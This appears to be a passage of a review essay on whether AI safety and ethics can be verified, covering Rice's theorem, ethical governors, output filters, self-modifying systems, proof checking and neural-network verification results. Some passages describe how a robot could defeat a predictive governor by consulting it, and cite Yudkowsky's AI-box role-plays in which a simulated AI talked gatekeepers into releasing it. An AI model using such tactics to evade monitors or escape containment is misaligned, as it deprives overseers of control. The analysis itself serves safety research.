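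The distinction between arbitrary and particular machines does not fully answer Alfonseca's argument, because a machine that runs whatever program it is given is itself a particular machine, and no algorithm can predict for every input whether it will halt. CSER grants this but replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible problem-solver would run programs that are likely to finish and to help. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and we do not usually call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

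Present-day AI agents write and run programs, so they come closer to Alfonseca's assumption than this reply suggests. But the ability to simulate any program is not enough for the conclusion. HaltHarm harms people whenever it reaches its last line, because that line carries out the harm. An agent that runs T on I and then harms no one does not behave like HaltHarm, however long T takes. Similarly, a programming language interpreter can run any program, and nobody has a general method for predicting which programs will finish. The interpreter's designers may still be able to prove that no program running in it can open a network connection, because it has no instruction for that. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if they do, it may be possible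 to prove that they will never take certain actions.

The remaining disagreement is about how useful restricted programs can be. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that approximate methods might reduce the error rate as far as we like, though never to zero. But they think such restricted programs could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because that would require taking in the state of the world. CSER thinks that an AI could outdo people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs. Computability theory does not settle which of them is right, because that depends on how general a program the tasks need.

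### Robots that do the opposite

An *ethical governor* is a module that checks a robot's conduct while the robot is working. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) argue that no such module can judge every robot correctly. Their observer has the programs of two interacting robots and can read their internal states and what they sense.

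Suppose a robot A is about to advise a robot B, which faces a dilemma and must turn left or right. The observer considers it ethical to advise "go left" and unethical to advise "go right". The module is supposed to predict whether A's advice will be ethical. A programmer can then build A so that it consults the module about its own next message. If the module predicts ethical advice, A sends "go right". If it predicts unethical advice, A sends "go left". The prediction is wrong in both cases. (In the full proof, A consults the module about whatever robot it meets, and the contradiction arises when it meets a copy of itself.)

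This proof applies to robots with limited memory and to any deterministic module, even one that no algorithm could replace, and it does not rely on the halting problem. It also assumes that the module must always answer yes or no and that the robot can consult it before acting. The contradiction does not arise if the module may answer "don't know" or if the robot cannot consult it. However, if the module is ordinary software, a hostile programmer with a copy could build it into the robot.

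A better solution is for the governor to judge A's message once it is written, instead of predicting it, and block it if necessary. A could still consult the governor and choose the forbidden advice, but the advice would never reach B. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers cannot in general rely on an ethical governor. Their argument supports this for a governor that has to predict a robot's choice, but not for one that inspects the finished message.

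Rice's theorem also may not apply to robots, because it is about programs that take an input, compute, and may or may not stop. A working robot senses and acts over and over without stopping, and each response comes within a fixed time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a version of the theorem for such machines. They describe a robot's behaviour by all the endless streams of interactions it can produce, where each interaction pairs a situation with the robot's response. A robot has a property P if all its streams satisfy P.

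Their Theorem 1 states that no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot has P, provided that P is non-trivial and two further conditions hold:

- *Regularity.* If a stream violates P, adding a period of idling at the start does not repair it. If a stream that consists only of idling violates P, adding any finite period of activity at the start does not repair it either.
- *Universality.* Every robot in the family can run any Turing machine, either on its own processor or by sending the work to an outside computer that reports the result.

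The proof has two cases, depending on whether a robot that only idles has P. If P is "never injures anyone", an idle robot has it. We can then build a robot that idles while running an arbitrary Turing machine in the background, a few steps in each cycle. If the Turing machine halts, the robot starts to behave like one that injures people. If P is "answers every distress call", an idle robot lacks it. We can then build a robot that behaves like one that has P while running the Turing machine in the same way, and that goes idle forever if the Turing machine halts. In both cases, the new robot has P exactly when the Turing machine never halts. Each cycle includes only a few steps of the background computation, so every response still arrives on time. A limit on response time therefore doesn't make P decidable.

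The two conditions limit what the theorem covers. "Greets somebody at least once" is not regular, because an idle stream violates it but would satisfy it if one greeting were added at the start. Obeying the traffic rules is regular if a later violation counts however the drive began, which is the natural reading. The universality condition fails for a robot with a fixed amount of memory and no outside help, because such a robot cannot run every Turing machine to the end.

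Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, who also have a theorem about testing robots interactively, recommend "correctness-by-construction", which means designing a system together with the proof that it behaves well. They do not conclude that verified robots are impossible.

### Building from proven parts

A group at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in Brazil makes a similar recommendation for AI in general. It first appeared in a preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and then in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that somebody has already written down the relevant human values as a *judge function* J, which a computer can evaluate. Given an input i and an output o, J(i, o) is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. A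 model M is aligned if

J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

Alignment here is a behavioural specification. If some models meet it and others do not, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every model whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues stress that this limit concerns arbitrary models. They propose starting with a finite stock of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it, rather than training a model and then checking whether it is aligned. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

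The proof that the operations preserve the property is essential. Großmann points out that alignment does not generally carry over from parts to wholes, and that individually aligned systems can form a harmful group.

They also propose a filter that runs J on each output before releasing it. If J rejects the output, the filter substitutes a harmless default answer that J accepts. The combined system then meets the specification, whatever the model does. The filter is a governor that checks finished messages, so the model cannot defeat it by running J first.

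The filter works only if the model finishes its output. One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, but a chatbot makes one pass after another until it produces an end-of-text marker, and it might never do so. Operators therefore impose a maximum length. An agent adds another loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues want every such system to be guaranteed to halt, for example through a counter that forces it into a final state. If the system must halt and its input is at most L bits long, an inspector can in principle try every input, about 2ᴸ of them, and see whether J accepts the output. Alignment is then decidable, though for a realistic L no computer could finish the check.

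Without a limit on input length, guaranteed halting does not make harmlessness decidable. For example, a program C can take a whole number n and run A on I for n steps. If A has halted by then, C prints the harmful string, and otherwise it prints "OK". C halts on every input, but it is harmless exactly when A never halts on I, so no algorithm can decide harmlessness for all programs of this kind. Melo and colleagues' claim that guaranteed halting also makes alignment and other properties decidable holds for their example, where the input has a fixed size, but not for halting machines in general.

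The filter also shifts some of the difficulty to the judge, J. If a model's output is a piece of software, J has to decide whether an arbitrary program is acceptable. Rice's theorem applies again if that depends on what the program will do. J could reject every program it cannot prove harmless, but it would also reject some that are useful and harmless. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty, and that a system guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned, even though its alignment is decidable.

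### Machines that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the finite check is not enough. He takes AGI, an AI with general abilities, to include the ability to rewrite its own program. Such a system might end up in any of infinitely many finite configurations, so he thinks a guarantee has to cover them all.

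His argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. According to the theorem, no algorithm can list exactly those statements in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, that are true in every finite structure. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, a logician can write a statement that describes a run of the machine from start to halt. This statement is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that listed all the statements true in every finite structure could therefore be used to list all the machines that never halt, which no algorithm can do.

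Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite system. This is most of what Melo and his colleagues claimed. It is also enough for most certificates, because a certificate covers a named system. A hospital buying diagnostic software does not need a guarantee for every possible computer. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out every guarantee for all sizes, since Turing's proof about his factorial program covers every n.

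The case for the broader guarantee therefore depends on self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita represents it by a rule Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). His Theorem 7 is that, under certain conditions on Φ and a property P, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) has the same status as x with respect to P (having it or lacking it). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the trait of keeping one's status under Φ. He concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. Lasting certificates would then be available only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

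That conclusion does not follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, P is "halts on every input", and Φ produces a new version that never halts on any input except possibly 0. The new version therefore lacks P, whatever the old one was like. Anyone who knows that the current version has P can correctly predict that the next version will lack it. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current version has P.

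Under other rules, prediction is impossible. Suppose that before answering question n, the new version computes the old version's answers to the first n questions. If any of them is 7, the new version prints the harmful string, and otherwise it gives the old version's answer to question n. Predicting whether the new version is safe then means deciding whether the old one ever prints 7. Program C, with "7" in place of the harmful string, shows that no algorithm can do this for every old version, even if all of them are harmless and always halt.

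Developers can, however, choose a rule that lets a system replace itself only with a version that comes with a formal proof of P, which a separate program checks before the change takes effect. Every later version would then have P, if the checker is sound and the system cannot alter it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme of this kind and objects that the system has to wait for each check and give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex. These drawbacks could be serious, but they do not make lasting certification impossible.

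The same scheme weakens his argument that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, and that the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A proof checker can be less capable than the system that writes the proofs. It can be a small, fixed program that people verify once.

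## Does a specification of how the machine computes escape Rice's theorem?

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits, so a certifier might avoid it by adding a requirement about how the machine works, such as a limit on how long it takes to answer. Fox argues that intelligence and morality already include such requirements, so Rice's theorem leaves open whether an algorithm could recognise intelligent or moral machines. This is correct about Rice's theorem, but structural traits can be undecidable for other reasons, and most time limits do not prevent this.

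### Structural traits can also be undecidable

Combining semantic traits with "and", "or" and "not" produces another semantic trait. Fox concludes that a list of purely behavioural requirements, however long, is undecidable as a whole unless every machine meets it or none does.

Some structural traits, such as having ten states, are easy to decide. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of running for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can check by running the program for seven steps.

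Fox uses the trait "has n states and halts on every input" to show that other structural traits are undecidable. The trait is structural because adding a state that the machine never enters changes the number of states but not the function. However, the proof that it is undecidable has a gap. It supposes that for each n some algorithm decides the trait, and then assumes that a single algorithm does so for every n. This does not follow. If all machines use the same tape symbols, only finitely many have a given number of states, apart from differences in what the states are called. With three symbols and five states, two of them for halting, there are 30⁹ machines, or about 20 trillion. Some finite list contains exactly those that halt on every input, and an algorithm that looks machines up in that list decides the trait. Nobody may ever know the list, but a trait is decidable as long as a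 correct algorithm exists. (Fox allows different machines to use different symbols. The list may then be infinite, but the step from many algorithms to one is still invalid.)

A slightly different trait repairs the proof, namely "has an even number of states and halts on every input":

1. Suppose an algorithm decides this trait. Take any machine M and count its states. If the number is odd, add an idle state that no instruction leads to.
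2. The resulting machine has an even number of states and computes the same function as M. It therefore has the trait exactly when M halts on every input.
3. So the algorithm could decide whether any machine halts on every input. That is a non-trivial semantic trait, and Rice's theorem rules this out.

The new trait is also structural, because adding an idle state can change an even number to an odd one. So Fox's conclusion still holds, and a structural trait can be undecidable.

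Fox also proves that one kind of structural trait is always undecidable. A trait T has two parts. The semantic part contains every machine M for which T contains all of [M], the machines that compute the same function as M. The structural part contains the rest of T. Fox's Theorem 8 states that T is undecidable if its semantic part is not empty and its structural part is finite and not empty. If an algorithm decided T, it could be modified to reject the finite list of machines in the structural part. It would then decide the semantic part, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

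For example, suppose a regulator approves every machine that never prints a particular harmful string and exempts one old program that does. The harmless machines are the semantic part of this trait, and the old program is the structural part. Exempting one program does not make the trait decidable. Few real requirements have this form, though, because infinitely many machines usually satisfy a condition on how machines work.

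### Intelligence and morality with a time limit

Fox calls a trait *time-bounded* if there is a computable limit t(n) such that every machine with the trait halts within t(n) steps on every input of length n. Proposition 9 shows that every non-trivial time-bounded trait is structural, because a programmer can add useless loops to any machine with the trait until it exceeds the limit. The slower machine computes the same function but lacks the trait. The proposition also covers memory and any other measurable resource that a programmer can always waste without changing the function.

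Fox conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded, and gives the example of a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. The delay would plausibly affect how intelligent we thought it was, even if its replies were impressive. Fox is more confident that superintelligence is time-bounded, because a superintelligent machine would have to beat people at every intellectual activity, including bullet chess, in which players have very little time.

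The argument about morality uses a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. The bus has less than a second to choose between driving off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, and hitting a car full of elderly people head-on at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If it deliberates for too long, it goes over the bluff, which Fox considers the worst outcome. We would not call a human driver immoral for freezing once, but Fox thinks a machine that deliberated too long to act in almost every such situation could not count as moral.

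Fox's definition of a *contained* machine, like the definition of a moral one, has a part about outputs and a part about how the machine computes them. The machine must never output classified information, and it must not leak any while it is working. If we change a contained machine so that it first writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then carries on as before, its outputs stay the same, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Alfonseca and colleagues considered only whether the output harms people. Fox agrees that their version is semantic and therefore undecidable, but thinks containment also depends on how the machine computes.

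Fox concludes that we still don't know whether intelligence and morality are decidable. Fox suggests proving that either trait is undecidable by showing that it meets the conditions of Theorem 8. But this cannot work if the conjectures are correct. A time-bounded trait never contains all of [M] for any M, because some machines in [M] are too slow. Its semantic part is therefore empty, while Theorem 8 requires a nonempty semantic part.

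Fox also cites role-playing experiments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as a reason to suspect that containment is undecidable. Yudkowsky played an AI and, in three of five trials, persuaded a human gatekeeper through a chat interface to let him out. These results suggest that containment is hard to maintain when people can be persuaded to end it, but they are not evidence about whether an algorithm could tell contained machines from others.

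Fox also states that a list of requirements joined by "and" must be structural if any one of them is, but there are exceptions. For example, "is harmless or has ten states" is structural, yet joining it with "is harmless" only requires the machine to be harmless, which is a behavioural requirement.

### Fast and harmless

Program C in the previous section, which runs another program for n steps when given the number n, shows that harmlessness can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. But C can be very slow relative to the length of its input, since a 20-digit number can require more than 10¹⁹ steps. Setting the number of steps to the length of the input instead makes the program fast, but harmlessness is still undecidable for programs of this kind.

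1. Pick any machine M. The aim is to find out whether M halts when it starts on a blank tape. This is undecidable too, because M can begin by writing any input it needs.
2. Build a machine N that simulates M for n steps when given an input of n symbols. N then prints "harm" if M has halted and "OK" if it has not.
3. N is fast. It keeps count by crossing off one input symbol for each simulated step. M cannot move more than n squares in n steps, so N never has to travel more than a few times n squares between one simulated step and the next. A limit of 10(n + 1)² steps is enough, whatever M is.
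4. If M halts after k steps, N prints "harm" on every input of k or more symbols. If M runs forever, N never prints it.
5. So N is harmless exactly when M never halts.

An algorithm that could decide the trait "answers within 10(n + 1)² steps and never prints 'harm'" would therefore solve the halting problem. The trait is time-bounded, so it is structural by Proposition 9, but it is still undecidable. It remains undecidable even for machines known to be fast, since every N is fast by design.

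A similar argument works for many definitions of morality. Suppose that some machine G is moral and would still be moral if it spent up to 10(n + 1)² extra steps on an irrelevant calculation. Suppose also that there is some output no moral machine would give. Let N simulate M for n steps, give the forbidden output if M has halted, and otherwise do what G does. N is then moral exactly when M never halts. Morality is therefore undecidable under any definition that meets these two conditions, even if Fox is right that it is time-bounded. It is less clear whether the argument works for intelligence, because N misbehaves only on inputs of at least k symbols, and a machine that gives nonsensical answers only to questions too long for anyone to read might still count as intelligent.

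The time limit in the bus example differs because it does not grow with the length of the input. In one second, a given computer can perform only a fixed number of steps and read a fixed amount of input. The trait is therefore decidable in principle by trying every input, though not in practice. Each check can also take a long time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that any algorithm that always correctly predicts what programs do in their first T steps must take nearly T steps on some of them. If it were much faster, a program could run the algorithm on its own text and use the remaining steps to do the opposite of what it predicted.

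A time limit helps in one way even if it grows with the input. Without a limit, as the previous section explained, no algorithm can catch every machine that fails the requirement "adds every pair of whole numbers correctly". With a limit, an inspector can try one pair after another, wait only as long as the limit allows, and eventually catch any machine that fails.

Some behavioural traits also become decidable when every program is certain to halt. One class of such programs computes the *primitive recursive* functions, using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Matos (2016) points out in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for these functions. An inspector can find out whether such a program prints 95 when given 36 and 59 by running it until it halts.

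Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which traits become decidable for this class and others like it, including programs that run in polynomial time. They include some that no finite list of questions could confirm. One example uses a numbering of all the programs in such a language. A program has the trait if, for every n, some program numbered n or lower gives the same first n answers. If the program under inspection is number 500, this holds for every n from 500 upward, because program 500 agrees with itself, so the inspector has to check only the smaller values of n. The program's number therefore helps to settle a question that its answers alone could not. Harmlessness does not become decidable in this way, because N can also be written in such a language.

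### Checking the time limit itself

An inspector who knows how N was built knows that it is fast. With an arbitrary machine, somebody has to check.

In 2008 Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to traits that depend only on the function a program computes and on how its running time grows. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) explains and generalises this result. Call two programs similar if they compute the same function and their running times on long inputs differ by no more than a constant factor. A trait is undecidable if some programs have it, others lack it, and every program similar to one with the trait also has it. For example, no algorithm can pick out the programs that correctly sort a list of n items in time proportional to n log n. The theorem requires a universal program that can run any other without changing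 how its running time grows. Machines with a single tape have such a program, but machines with several tapes apparently do not.

An algorithm can decide whether a machine has ten states. This does not contradict the theorem, because a machine with eleven states can compute the same function at about the same speed. Any non-trivial trait that an algorithm can decide on these machines must likewise hold for some program and fail for another that computes the same function at about the same speed.

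Asperti's theorem applies to time limits only up to a constant factor, but a certificate might give an exact limit, such as 100n + 1 steps. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, determined which exact limits an algorithm can check. They depend on whether the machine has a single tape for both input and work, as Fox's machines do, or more than one tape.

| Time limit for an input of length n | Checkable with one tape? | Checkable with several tapes? |
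|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Yes | Yes |
| n + 1 steps | Yes | No |
| 100n + 1 steps | Yes | No |
| 10(n + 1)² steps | No | No |
| Some polynomial in n, not specified | No | No |

For machines with several tapes, no algorithm can check even whether a machine always halts within n + 1 steps, where n is the length of the input. A machine can read one input symbol per step while it simulates another machine, M, on a separate tape. If M halts before the input ends, the first machine loops forever. Otherwise, it stops when the input ends. The first machine therefore halts within n + 1 steps on every input exactly when M never halts.

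A machine with one tape has to move back and forth to keep count, which takes longer. Gajser proves that an algorithm can check whether a one-tape machine meets any ordinary time limit that grows more slowly than n log n. A machine that meets such a limit can do no more than a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed amount of memory and reads its input once. If the machine answers only yes or no, and "yes" counts as harm, an inspector can convert it into an automaton and work out whether it ever answers yes, so "fast and harmless" is decidable. But a finite automaton cannot even tell whether the brackets match in a formula of arbitrary length.

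The check can also be extremely slow. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (Gajser, 2013) gives a method for showing that a non-deterministic machine, one that may have several possible next steps, breaks the limit of 100n + 1 steps. For a machine with q states, the method takes time on the order of q¹⁰², even if it guesses correctly at every choice. With 50 states, that is about 10¹⁷³.

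### Conditions that an inspector can check

For many undecidable requirements, the certifier can instead check a stricter condition on the program's text. The bank, for example, requires that its lending program never read the religion field. No algorithm can decide this for every program, because a program could simulate M and read the field only if M halts. But an inspector can check line by line that the program contains no instruction for reading the field. If the program has no other access to that information, the applicant's religion cannot affect its decision.

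The condition on the text is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, so the bank would also reject a program that reads the field and ignores it. Melo and colleagues give an example from machine learning. A model estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, so its answer should always lie between 0 and 1. Its designers can add a final step that forces every number into that range. Anyone who sees this step knows that the model meets the requirement, without studying the millions of calculations before it. A model without the step might also stay within the range, but an inspector who required the step would reject it.

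Baldan and colleagues prove that, for every function that meets the requirement, a sound verifier that always gives an answer must wrongly reject at least one program that computes it. Suppose the requirement is harmlessness, and let V be such a verifier and g any harmless function. Write a program that runs V on the program's own text, prints "harm" if V accepts it, and computes g if V rejects it. V is sound, so it cannot accept this program, which would then be harmful. V therefore rejects it, and the program computes g, which is harmless. The rejected program does not have to be much longer than the verifier. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify some safe program of about n bits.

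That paper also points out that a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program correctly. It is enough to specify which programs it must admit and which it must reject, and to find a checkable condition that every program in the first group meets and no program in the second group does. The rest can go either way. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were atypical and came from deliberately adversarial programs. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but less so about a developer who wants to hide something.

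How much acceptable behaviour a checkable condition excludes also depends on the trait. Suppose the requirement is to answer every question, and an inspector has a checkable condition that guarantees it. An algorithm can then list all the programs that meet the condition as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. A new program can answer question n by working out Pₙ's answer to that question and adding one. It answers every question, but it differs from each Pₙ on question n. No program that meets the condition computes the same function, so the condition excludes this behaviour however a programmer implements it.

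An inspector can avoid this loss for harmlessness if a computer can recognise a harmful output. The inspector could require every program to end with an output filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose, which here would replace "harm" with "OK". Every harmless function still has a program of this form, because the filter never changes a harmless answer. A built-in step counter can enforce a time limit in the same way, though the counter uses some of that time. An inspector who found the filter and the counter in N could certify it as fast and harmless without knowing whether M ever halts.

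## What can be proved about one particular machine?

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every machine correctly, but a certificate concerns only one machine, and someone may still find a proof about it. Researchers have found such proofs for simple ethical robots, aircraft advisory systems and image classifiers.

### Robots with explicit reasons

A *belief-desire-intention agent* is a program that stores its beliefs, its goals, and the goals it is currently pursuing, and uses rules to choose actions based on them. A "belief" here is an entry in memory, such as "the field is empty". *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents an agent of this kind that follows a given ethical policy, and proves that it chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs.

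Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, return to one of the examples from that work, an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as the worst outcome, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Up to four plans may be available:

| Plan | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Land in an empty field | Nothing |
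| Land on an empty public road | Property |
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Land in a field with people in it | People |

The agent prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. If it can reach only the road and the field with people in it, it lands on the road.

The proof uses *model checking*, which follows every path that a program could take, whatever information it receives, and checks whether a stated property always holds. Here, each of the four plans may or may not be available, which gives 15 combinations with at least one plan. The model checker confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it has no empty field to land in. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports more generally that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if all its other options are worse.

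Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. A second robot stood in for a person and walked towards an object that the researchers had labelled dangerous. The first robot predicted where the second was going, found three points where it could block the way, and simulated what would happen at each. A decision module then compared the options using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The robot intervened, although this took it closer to the danger, and then continued to its own destination.

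The researchers verified only the decision module. Their model checker gave it every possible combination of beliefs and comparisons between options. With two options, the check produced 1,192 states and took less than a minute per law. With three, it was still running after a week. When the researchers assumed that the comparisons were consistent (if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C), it finished in about three days per law, after 1.7 million states. Without that assumption, the checker found a case in which the module chose nothing because each option was worse than some other option.

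The proved properties cover the module's reasons as well as its choice. One is that if the module picks an option that takes the robot further from where a human told it to go, it has calculated that the alternative would put the human in more danger. This is a structural specification. A look-up table that produced the same choices would not satisfy it, because it would not have made the calculation. A hospital that must show it allocated an organ on medical need would want this type of proof, but it would need a program whose reasons are written out as this module's are.

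The proof does not show that the reasons are true. Bremner and colleagues say that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that its actions are "taken for the right reasons". Fisher likewise said in a workshop talk that this kind of verification covers what a system tries to do and why. The robot assumes that people walk in straight lines and that they don't know which objects are dangerous. If a person turns a corner, the robot may act on a false prediction, and the proof will still be correct.

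The program that is checked may also differ from the one the machine runs. Bremner and colleagues translated their module from Python into a Java model before checking it, so a mistake in the translation could have gone unnoticed. Some agent languages avoid this risk. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of GWENDOLEN, whose model checker works directly on the code the agent will run.

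### When no algorithm can find the right choice

The robot's decision module takes its predictions as given. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a dilemma in which no algorithm could always supply the prediction.

An engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch. She may have reformed, or the software may someday send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot guard can read all the code and has unlimited time to decide what to do with her. The code determines which choice is right. If the software is safe, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. Otherwise, it must keep her in custody.

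To make that choice, the robot has to find out whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction. This problem is undecidable, even for programs that always finish in time proportional to the length of their input. The proof is much the same as the one for "fast and harmless" machines in the previous section. So for any robot, there is some software that leads it to hold an innocent engineer forever or release a guilty one.

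Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a right choice exists. They accept that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial. They also worry that a government could misuse their theorem by calling a war crime a "provably" unavoidable exception. The theorem would not support that excuse unless the robot had faced such a case.

They recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The robot guard could follow the same rule and install the software only if the engineer provides a proof, which a simple program can always check. The robot would reject some safe software for lack of a proof, as with any sufficient condition, but it would no longer have to answer an undecidable question.

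### Bounding what a neural network can do

Trained neural networks consist of many additions and multiplications, together with simple functions such as *ReLU*, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. They do not come with a list of beliefs. Melo and colleagues point out that if the inputs have a fixed size and precision, trying them all would settle any question about the outputs. But even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its 3,072 values, has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possibilities, which is too many to try.

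Verifiers instead prove claims about whole regions of inputs at once. The most common claim is *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to a particular input alters the network's output. Suppose a tiny network receives two sensor readings, x and y, computes u = ReLU(x + y) and v = ReLU(x − y), and reports an obstacle if u − v is more than 0.7. When both readings are 0.5, u − v is 1, so the network reports an obstacle. The claim to prove is that it will still report one if each reading changes by up to 0.1.

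1. Both readings are between 0.4 and 0.6. So x + y, and therefore u, is between 0.8 and 1.2. Similarly, x − y is between −0.2 and 0.2, so v is between 0 and 0.2.
2. The output u − v is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is too low to prove the claim. The bound is pessimistic, because u is smallest when both readings are 0.4, whereas v is largest when x is 0.6 and y is 0.4.
3. Consider two cases. If x is no greater than y, then v is 0 and the output is x + y, which is at least 0.8.
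4. If x is greater than y, the output is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is also at least 0.8.
5. The output is above 0.7 in both cases, so the claim is true.

Steps 1 and 2 are *bound propagation*, in which the verifier carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If the ranges are too wide, it splits the problem into cases, as in steps 3 and 4. In *constraint solving*, the verifier instead writes the network and the opposite of the claim as equations and inequalities, and tries to show that they have no solution. Many tools combine the two.

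Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting, but probably no method can avoid it for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a claim of this type. A fast method for all such networks would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

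The proof turns logic puzzles, such as 3-SAT, into networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or not-b or c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The example condition becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s = a + (1 − b) + c, which equals 1 if the condition is met. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every condition's term 1 and every variable's term 0.

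### What verifiers can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and case splitting on graphics processors. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Claims proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
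| ACAS Xu, advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers of sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Classifiers of images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. Some claims about VGG16 allowed only a single pixel to change. The collision-avoidance networks are far smaller, but the claims about them can cover ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, which is closer to what an inspector wants to know. When researchers first proposed the collision-avoidance problems, some took days to check. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

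Chatbots use transformers, which are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The claims allowed each colour value to change by at most one level out of 255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had already removed the easiest claims and nearly all those with known counterexamples. The best tool left more than a third of the remaining claims unsettled after 100 seconds on each.

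*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the general problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder, the type that reads text, give a particular answer. This problem is undecidable for idealised transformers. It becomes decidable when the arithmetic has fixed precision, but in some settings no method can be fast in every case.

The competition also shows how little of a language system these proofs cover. The sentence classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. A separate language model, which the proofs leave out, first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The claims concern boxes that contain the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The verifiers refuted most of these claims, but a counterexample is only a list of 30 numbers and may not correspond to any sentence.

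Verifiers can also be wrong. One set of 50 problems contained only false claims with well-hidden counterexamples. One tool reported that it had proved 12 of them and another 18, and both earned points for these results under the scoring rules. A third tool, which uses a statistical method for some large networks, reported that it had proved 190 of the 200 claims about images in 100 categories. The organisers counted 19 of those results as wrong after allowing for tiny rounding differences between computers. If a verifier also produced a checkable proof, users would not have to take its results on trust, and Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

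### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

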